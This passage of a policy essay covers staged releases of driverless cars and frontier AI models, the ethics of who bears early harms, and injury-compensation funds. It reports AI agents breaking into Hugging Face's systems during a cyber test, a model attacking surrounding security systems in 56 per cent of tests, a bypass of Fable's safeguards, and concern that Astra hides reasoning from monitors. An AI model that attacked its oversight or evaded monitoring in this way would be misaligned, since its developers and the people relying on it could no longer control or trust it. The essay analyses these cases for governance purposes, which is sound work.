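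Waymo's record in Phoenix shows that a careful company can operate safely without a demanding permit. The company built its longest-running service there under light rules, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers. However, this record provides little evidence about how a less careful company would perform.

Comparing states is also difficult because one state's rules affect how companies operate in others. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide after California suspended its permits, and Waymo stopped using freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida after an order that applied only in California. States with few rules of their own have therefore had some protection from California's rules, while their residents got new services earlier. If California dropped its permits, the other states' record might get worse too.

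## Releasing frontier AI models in stages

Driverless-car companies in California need the state's permission for each stage of deployment. AI developers choose most of their own stages, and they can limit much more than the number of users.

### What a developer can stage

A developer decides who can use a model, how they access it, and which requests it will carry out. The developer also decides whether to publish the *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

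| What the developer sets | Tight limit | Loose limit | What it can do after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Its own staff, or a few vetted organisations | Anyone who signs up | Close accounts |
| Capabilities | Block risky requests | Answer nearly everything | Block more requests |
| Interface | A chat window | Connections that let the model run inside other software | Switch the connections off |
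| Weights | Keep them on its own servers | Let anyone download them | Nothing about copies people already have |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose every component is public. More open releases make outside research easier and misuse harder to control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, limit how much each customer uses, and revoke access.

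A developer can also loosen one limit while tightening another. It might offer a model to everyone but block the most dangerous uses, or give a few trusted customers a version with hardly any blocks.

Exposure sometimes depends on factors unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power.

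### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. Solaiman describes how the company released the bigger versions over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied the risks.

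OpenAI did learn something from comparing the sizes. In November it reported a survey in which readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest version seemed unlikely to change much. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

This does not show that the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be dangerous. Propagandists also rarely say which software wrote their posts, so OpenAI could easily have missed some misuse. The delay's usefulness also depended on nobody else building a similar model, but in August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full-size GPT-2.

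OpenAI could not have reversed any of these stages, because it published the weights each time. If it had discovered serious misuse that autumn, it could have withheld the largest version, but people would still have had the other three.

### Attackers need only one flaw

By 2026 developers faced a more concrete danger. Their best models could find software flaws that let an outsider break into a computer or take it over. Such a model helps both the people who fix these flaws and the people who exploit them, but an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to fix nearly all of them.

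Suppose a widely used program has 20 serious flaws. Defenders fix a share *d* of them, and attackers have a chance *a* of finding each one. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw that is still open is

1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]^20.

| Share of flaws fixed | Chance of an open flaw being found, if *a* = 10% | The same, if *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 64% | Almost 100% |
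| 80% | 33% | 88% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

Fixing half of the flaws reduces the danger from weak attackers by only about a quarter, and barely reduces the danger from strong ones. The benefit of defence therefore behaves much like a threshold benefit, and the threshold gets sharper as attackers improve.

The table also shows why timing matters. If everyone gets a better model at once, and it raises the attackers' chance of finding each flaw from 10 to 50 per cent, defenders have to fix 80 per cent of the flaws to bring the risk back to its original level. If defenders get the model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers have it.

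The sum leaves out some of the defenders' advantages. They can check a program before anyone uses it, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately. Attackers also can't exploit every flaw they find. But a public release makes it very likely that some attacker will have the model.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as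 many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covers power, water, health care and communications, and many members maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

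Choosing users this way can bring much of the benefit forward. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, although almost none of them has used Mythos. Fifty companies chosen at random would have spent much of their time on software that nobody else runs. As with putting all the connected cars in one lane, picking a few of the right users gives the developer a benefit that seems to need millions of them.

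It also reduces the early harm, though perhaps by less than one might expect from the small number of partners, because the risk depends on how many people can use the model. If 200 organisations each gave it to 50 employees, there would be 10,000 users. At the illustrative rate used earlier, of one disastrous user in 100,000, the chance of a disaster would be about 10 per cent. Vetting would have to make each user ten times less likely to cause a disaster to bring that down to 1 per cent.

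### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The benefit arrives only when someone patches the flaw, and this turned out to be the slow part. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had these results:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
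| Of these, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had asked to see some of the 530 reports before anyone had checked them. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had patches. Among flaws of every severity, 97 out of 1,596, or 6 per cent, had patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

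The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic replies, in effect, that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk, and that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that outsiders had to take most of the 10,000 on trust.

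Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Most of the evidence Anthropic cites against him concerns other abilities. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, which takes more than finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is more relevant, but the comparison is between different versions of Firefox. Mythos may therefore have been only somewhat better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them, in which case keeping it from the public was still sensible.

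Few flaws have been patched, and if volunteers are already struggling with the reports they have, giving the model to more people who find flaws will mostly add to the backlog. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that could fix their own code moved faster, using a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The next users of a model like Mythos should therefore be organisations that can fix what they find, or people who will help the volunteers fix flaws.

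### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

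Smaller AI systems called classifiers select which requests to block. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some disguised ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Splitting the model this way gave the public most of its benefits without waiting for the cybersecurity problem to be solved. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that later versions of Fable and Mythos scored 74.6 per cent and 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific work, so the safeguards made little difference there. They are a bigger obstacle for a volunteer who maintains an important program and has no vetted access. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

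The timing of Fable's release is harder to explain. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos to the public. It released Fable a week later. Anthropic says it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that outside experts and government testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. The work may well have been nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic hadn't specified in either of its Glasswing updates what test result would be good enough for release, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed its standard.

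### Nineteen days offline

The American government had begun to take a larger part in such releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days. It also created a clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power instead. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable became public.

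The government cited national security. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw.

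Anthropic objected that these flaws were minor and already known. It tested several older or weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would set a standard that no new model could meet. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process based on statute, clear rules and technical evidence.

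If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass added very little danger, because an attacker could already have used something else. But the company was judging its own product, and three weeks earlier it had warned that misuse of such a model could cause severe harm. Officials who heard that someone had got past the safeguards could not know immediately whether the problem was narrow or the first sign of a wider one. A short pause also disrupted most users fairly little, since they still had Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals, just as Americans could get other Covid-19 vaccines while Johnson & Johnson's was on hold.

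The form of the order is harder to defend. A user's nationality is weak evidence of whether a request is dangerous. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable. Those defenders may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. The government could have asked Anthropic to block all of Fable's cybersecurity work for a few weeks, much as California later kept Waymo off freeways while letting it use other streets. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

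Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that the directive was a punishment, but when officials suspend a product without publishing their reasons, people will look for other motives.

### The terms of return

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

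Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply computing power for government research.

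Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first. The scale would provide a real checkpoint if the government and the companies agreed in advance on a score that justified suspending a model. In June they had to argue about the standard while the model was already offline.

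OpenAI faced similar pressure that month. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the administration wanted the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described this as a request to limit the model to vetted partners. So within four weeks of an order based on voluntary cooperation, the government had tried to decide who could use two companies' newest models.

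### Harm before release

OpenAI's experience that summer showed that a model can cause harm before it has any customers. During a test of cybersecurity skills, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring.

In a separate case, OpenAI let a limited number of employees use a model built to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests and monitoring. This small stage worked as it should and is a good example of learning by doing, since a few employees using the model found faults that could have affected a great many customers.

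These cases are a problem for any scheme that regulates only public release. A driverless car in a garage can't hit anyone, but a model that can act on its own may do damage from inside the laboratory if its connections to the outside world are poorly controlled. The number of customers is then a bad measure of exposure. Better measures would be the number of tasks the model runs and the systems it can reach while running them.

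### The release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts the risks of its models into levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed early signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

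Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards. It now judged the safeguards good enough and released Astra to the public on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

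Like Anthropic, OpenAI held back the most dangerous capabilities from the public. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. But while Anthropic's partners had worked with Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable, most defenders had to wait until after Astra's public launch to use its advanced capabilities. They therefore had less of a head start in case someone got past Astra's safeguards.

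OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns, which it can do only because the model runs on its own servers.

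Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The rule of three applies here too, so even 100 clean tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, which is high for a model that runs millions of tasks.

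OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that Astra writes down as it works. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that safety experts were worried because Astra seemed to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models. If so, monitoring is a weaker safeguard for Astra than it was for those less capable models.

### Who decides at OpenAI's checkpoints

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more formal sequence, in which a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also begun to use safety cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described matching the rigour of safety cases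 in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

These stages are similar to California's, but OpenAI runs them itself. Under its framework, a group of senior employees recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In a vaccine trial, an independent board sees the results first, and a regulator makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders have to weigh the danger of a release against the money and competitive lead they would lose by waiting.

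Developers sometimes choose to delay a release. In late September OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, and Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, identified it as GPT-6.1 Astra. The halt is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a release, but it doesn't show how many doubtful models have passed those checks.

### When rivals catch up

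When a developer releases a model in stages, it restricts access only to its own model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating five months after the first users got access to Mythos Preview. The two companies measure danger differently, but this timing suggests that the leader's head start is a matter of months.

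Defenders may not be able to do enough in that time. Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software by May. Maintainers had patched 75 in about seven weeks. They would have to work seven times as fast to finish in a year, and 14 times as fast to finish in six months. The pace has probably risen since, because many of the reports were only a few weeks old, but continued scanning will also have found more flaws.

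Still, even a short head start is useful if defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, but competition could shorten it. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated safety pause with rival laboratories, but that reaching agreement might be difficult. A company that waits alone gives up business, and if a rival releases a similar model a month later, the public gets only a month of extra safety.

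### Published weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch Fable off in one evening because the model ran on computers the company controlled. This would have been impossible if people had been able to download the weights. Solaiman notes that developers cannot easily track misuse of downloadable models, and that users can weaken or remove the safety controls. Limiting downloads to approved people is also unreliable because any of them can share a copy. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

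Publishing weights has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model properly, and a few large companies have less control over who may use it. A small, little-known security team can use it without being vetted. For a model that adds little to what attackers already have, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk.

If a model gives attackers a new capability, however, publishing its weights is a full launch that nobody can reverse. The earlier examples showed that a good pilot or laboratory test is much more useful before an irreversible step. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, wait until defenders have patched the flaws it finds, and publish the weights only when similar tools are common.

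Recalling a model also does little good if other models have the same capability. One of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If K2.7's weights are public too, the June directive could not have kept that capability from anyone.

Unapproved people can gain access to a restricted model even when its weights stay secret. Solaiman points out that approved users may share their passwords or screens, and that the developer cannot fully monitor this.

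Much of the protection therefore has to come from thousands of ordinary organisations, most of which will never be among the first users of a model like Mythos. Anthropic advises them to install security updates faster. It also advises them to require more than one proof of identity at login and to keep thorough logs, because both help even when a patch comes too late.

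## Who bears the early costs

A deployment can do far more good than harm and still treat some people unfairly. Suppose a country has 100 cities of a million people each. A new technology injures 10 people in the first city to try it, then prevents 1,000 equally serious injuries spread evenly across the country. The country has 990 fewer injuries overall. But the first city suffers 10 injuries and avoids 10, so it gets no net benefit, while each of the other 99 cities avoids 10 injuries and suffers none.

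If the government had picked the first city by lot, then before the draw everyone in the country could have expected a hundred times as much benefit as harm. After the draw, people in the first city could expect no net gain. Whether they have a complaint therefore depends partly on how the city was chosen and on whether one weighs their expected benefits and harms before or after the choice.

### Four ways to justify an early harm

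People who agreed to a risk have a weaker complaint if it harms them. But consent justifies a risk only if people know about it, are free to refuse, and can avoid the risk by refusing. A robotaxi passenger may meet all three conditions, but a person crossing the road in front of the robotaxi cannot avoid the risk by refusing it.

Imposing early costs on people without their consent can be justified if everyone had an equal chance of benefiting beforehand. This requires that everyone could expect to gain when officials made the decision. Choosing a city by lottery can meet this requirement, but letting a company pick the most convenient city may not.

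Reciprocity means that people put up with risks from each other because they all share in the benefits. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of ambulances, which may break ordinary traffic rules. This makes everyone slightly more likely to be run over, but anyone might need an ambulance one day. The argument fails for people who bear the risk and will never use the service.

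Compensation requires the people who gain to pay for the losses of those who are harmed. This works only if money can repair the loss and can actually reach the victims.

### Judging by the risk or by the outcome

Contractualist philosophers hold that an action is right only if one can justify it to each person it affects. They do not think many small benefits can outweigh one person's terrible loss, so they would not kill one person to spare millions a headache. They disagree about what to do when everyone has a small risk of a terrible loss.

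Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging each person's prospects before the decision. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.

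On this prior-risk view, officials should choose the second vaccine, as a parent thinking only of their own child would. On the rival outcome view, the roughly 1,000 children who will die have a much stronger complaint than children left with a paralysed leg, so officials should choose the first vaccine and leave a million children disabled.

That is hard to accept, but Rüger finds an equally awkward case for the prior-risk view. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them thin. He will either shoot at the thin box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring those hostages slightly but permanently. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists say you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the thin one, with an expected well-being of 9.62 rather than 9.52 on a scale from 0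 (death) to 10 (full health). The prior-risk view would therefore let someone die to spare the others a minor injury, only because nobody knows who that person is.

Dengvaxia, the dengue vaccine, raised a similar problem. A Filipino child whose dengue history was unknown had better prospects with the vaccine, although it was bound to make some children worse off. On the prior-risk view, this was excusable while nobody had a practical test to find those children, but not once a cheap test existed. The view needs to include a duty to look for such a test, so that officials don't benefit from their own ignorance.

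Another problem with the outcome view is that it could permit a pilot and forbid its expansion, even though each person's risk is the same. Endörfer applies the view in full only when somebody is almost certain to suffer the harm. If the risk is one in a million per person, a pilot with 10,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of harming anyone, while a deployment to ten million is almost certain to harm somebody. A developer could also split the expansion into a thousand stages, each small enough to be permitted. Officials who take this view therefore have to judge the whole planned deployment, not each stage separately.

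### A pedestrian who never joined a trial

In 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. State regulators had approved the service, but she had not agreed to help test it. She could have avoided driverless cars only by staying off the streets where they drove.

The prior-risk view may still justify such a service. If a driverless car is safer than the human driver it replaces, pedestrians may be safer from its first day, whether or not they ever ride in one. Waymo's injury record now supports this for the streets where it operates. But nobody has such a record at the start of a deployment, so the company must rely on a forecast to justify the risk to pedestrians.

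Reciprocity is a weak argument here. Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a part falls off an aeroplane. A pedestrian who never uses robotaxis is in much the same position unless the streets become safer for her too.

### What parents in the malaria pilots knew

Parents in the malaria vaccine pilots could refuse the vaccine, but critics said parents didn't have enough information to decide. In February 2020, Doshi reported in *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"* that health workers were not telling parents their children were in a study. WHO's training material mentioned the higher rates of meningitis and cerebral malaria in the earlier trial, but not the doubled death rate among girls. The bioethicist Charles Weijer, lead author of international guidance on trials that randomise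 whole areas, said such a trial required informed consent.

WHO replied that this was a "pilot introduction", not research. The three countries were giving the vaccine as part of routine vaccination, which did not require written consent. Health workers told communities about it through talks and outreach, and WHO treated a parent's decision to bring a child as implied consent. WHO also said there was "insufficient evidence" to call the deaths among girls even a potential risk.

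The dispute was partly about whether the programme counted as research, as van der Graaf, Macklin and colleagues describe in *Integrating public health programs and research after the malaria vaccine implementation program*. If it did, stricter rules applied. The organisers had registered it as a clinical trial, which supports the critics' view that it was research. Brown (2020) argued in *Is Implied Consent Ethically Permissible in WHO's Malaria Vaccine Pilot Introduction* that the programme's social value could not excuse weaker consent, especially for children.

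WHO's position on the girls' deaths is hard to defend, whatever the programme is called. The possible danger to girls was serious enough for the pilots to investigate, so parents should have been told about it. A frightening warning might have kept children from a vaccine that turned out to save lives, but that is a reason to word the warning carefully, not to omit it. The pilots later found that girls were not at extra risk, but this doesn't answer the critics, because parents in 2019 could not have known it.

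The other justifications fit the pilots better, because the children who faced the risk also stood to gain from the vaccine, and the areas that began first were chosen at random.

### Waiting outside a restricted AI release

Suppose a small hospital did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its larger rivals may already have used the model to fix their software. If attackers get a similar model before the hospital fixes its own, the hospital will be an easier target. It benefits when Glasswing partners fix software that it also uses, but not when the flaw is in software that only it uses.

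The hospital did not consent to this arrangement and did not have an equal chance of being chosen, because Anthropic favoured organisations whose software or services many people rely on. But it would probably be worse off if Anthropic had given everyone the model, because attackers would have had it too. Its complaint is stronger if the restriction lasts longer than the danger requires, or if only organisations with a security team can realistically apply for access. Partners that gained an early advantage could reasonably share their tools and fixes with the hospital.

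### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Compensation can go to everyone who bears a risk or only to those who suffer harm. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of being injured. An airline could pay each of them 50 cents in advance, or pay $500,000 to each person who is injured. With ten injuries expected, either scheme should cost $5 million.

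Endörfer argues that the prior-risk view gives no reason to prefer the second scheme, because both schemes are worth 50 cents to everyone in advance. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents.

The obvious reply is that most people would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion. He points out that each contributor's share might still be small, but few governments would choose a scheme that cost 20,000 times as much. In practice, both views therefore support paying the people who are injured.

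They differ more over deaths, which money cannot compensate for. On Endörfer's version of the outcome view, an activity that is almost certain to kill someone is wrong unless it prevents a greater number of comparable harms. A robotaxi service that is almost certain to kill someone would therefore be wrong if it only saved passengers time, but could be permissible if it prevented more deaths than it caused.

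### How America compensates vaccine injuries

The United States has had a no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries since 1988. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), Congress created it after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise their prices. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the scheme. Millions of people who benefit from vaccines thus each contribute a little to compensate the few who are injured.

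Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. If a listed injury appears within the stated time after vaccination, the court usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, claimants have to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them. The scheme usually pays their lawyers even if they lose.

By August 2026 the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program had paid about $5.6 billion, and about half of the 26,670 decided claims had succeeded, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Around 60 per cent of awards came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA says that about one person is compensated per million doses, but its totals for 2006 to 2024 work out to nearly two per million.

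Claims take two to three years on average. The law allows only eight officials, called special masters, to decide them, and a $250,000 cap on compensation for injury or death has not risen since 1988. Legal costs have also grown. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites estimates that 85 per cent of the scheme's money reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary lawsuits. Based on HRSA's figures for awards and lawyers' fees, the share was 89 per cent over the scheme's lifetime, but only 69 per cent in the 2025 financial year.

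People injured by Covid-19 vaccines have to use a separate, much less generous compensation scheme for emergency products. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that they must claim within a year of vaccination and provide medical documents showing that the vaccine directly caused a serious injury or death. Officials, rather than judges, decide the claims. People had filed 14,152 claims related to Covid-19 by June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible and paid 60.

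About three-quarters of the rejections were for late claims or missing medical records, so they don't show whether a vaccine did harm, though many of the rejected claims may have had no merit. A one-year deadline would also exclude many harms like Dengvaxia's, which became clear only in the third year. The United States therefore gives its weakest protection to people who take a new vaccine in an emergency, when doctors know least about its risks.

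### What a fund for AI injuries would need

Several writers have proposed similar schemes for AI. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, calls for a state-backed fund for people harmed by AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, where a company may hurt someone despite following the rules. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, proposes one for patients injured by medical AI. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a plan by the legal scholar Pearl for victims of driverless-car crashes. A sales tax on the cars would pay for it, and manufacturers that joined would have to share data and help improve designs. Victims who accepted an award would give up their right to sue.

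Driverless cars also show why such a fund needs money before the first stage. Suppose the average payment is $100,000 per injury crash, and cars have injury crashes at Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 per million miles. A levy of 6.7 cents a mile would cover the payments. But the 50,000 miles that California requires in a testing phase would raise only $3,350, far less than one average payment. The developer or the government would have to put money in first, and a levy on later users could repay it.

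If the government pays for everything, developers have less reason to be careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds wide support for no-fault compensation but much less for full state funding, except where the government is closely involved, as in a sandbox. A flat levy has the same weakness, since a careless developer pays no more than a careful one. A fund could charge more to developers with worse records.

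General-purpose AI is harder to cover. A vaccinated person usually has a record of the dose, but a victim of fraud may never learn which model, if any, wrote the message. The fund would need access to developers' logs and a list of injuries that people can recognise and link to a product. The list would need protection from political pressure. KFF reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants the vaccine scheme to cover autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. KFF also reports that some people fear such additions could bankrupt the scheme.

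A fund is only one option. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares no-fault schemes with ordinary lawsuits and with legal immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose more. For catastrophes, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers a model state law that would make frontier developers liable even if they had been careful. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still depend on the developer having enough money to pay.

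### Delay has victims too

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also causes deaths. In RAND's scenarios for driverless cars, waiting results in hundreds of thousands of additional deaths, and children died of malaria while organizers raised money for the vaccine pilots. These people count under both contractualist views, because delay increases their risk beforehand and their deaths are as bad as any that the technology causes.

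It may matter that nobody can name them. In another of Frick's examples, a mine's owners can either rescue a trapped miner named Jones or make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of death from 3 to 1 per cent. Frick would rescue Jones, although the safety work would save two lives on average. Rüger notes that Frick accepts a limit. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick thinks that at some number like that the owners should choose the safety work. But regulators rarely face such a choice, because when they decide on a permit, nobody can yet identify the pedestrians a car will hit or those it will spare.

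A stronger objection is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release fumes that would kill a sixth. She thought the hospital should not make the gas, although it would be acceptable to give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one. A company that deploys a dangerous product is more like the hospital making the gas than the one giving out the drug.

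The regulator's position is less clear. Officials who refuse a permit stop willing people from using something that might save them, which is more than failing to help. They may still give extra weight to harm that the technology causes, but they should say how much. In the earlier Dengvaxia example, testing children before vaccinating them avoided about 65 hospital cases that the vaccine would have caused, but failed to prevent about 293 others. A government that chooses to test on those grounds treats a case it causes as at least four and a half times as bad as one it fails to prevent. On Waymo's figures, the benefits of its cars would outweigh the harms even if a crash they cause counted up to about 5.6 times as much as one they prevent, and even if they are blamed for every injury crash they were in.

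People harmed by delay can seldom claim compensation, because nobody can tell which of them an earlier start would have saved. But they can reasonably ask officials to avoid delays from which nobody learns anything.

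## Setting conditions tied to scale

A regulator might tell a company, "Once you have a million users, you must send us your accident figures every month." This condition specifies what to count (users), the threshold (a million) and the evidence required (accident figures). But it leaves out who judges the figures, what happens if they don't arrive, and how to shrink the service if they are bad, so the company could report terrible results every month and keep growing.

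### Compute, users and revenue

Three laws already in force use different measures to decide which AI companies have extra duties.

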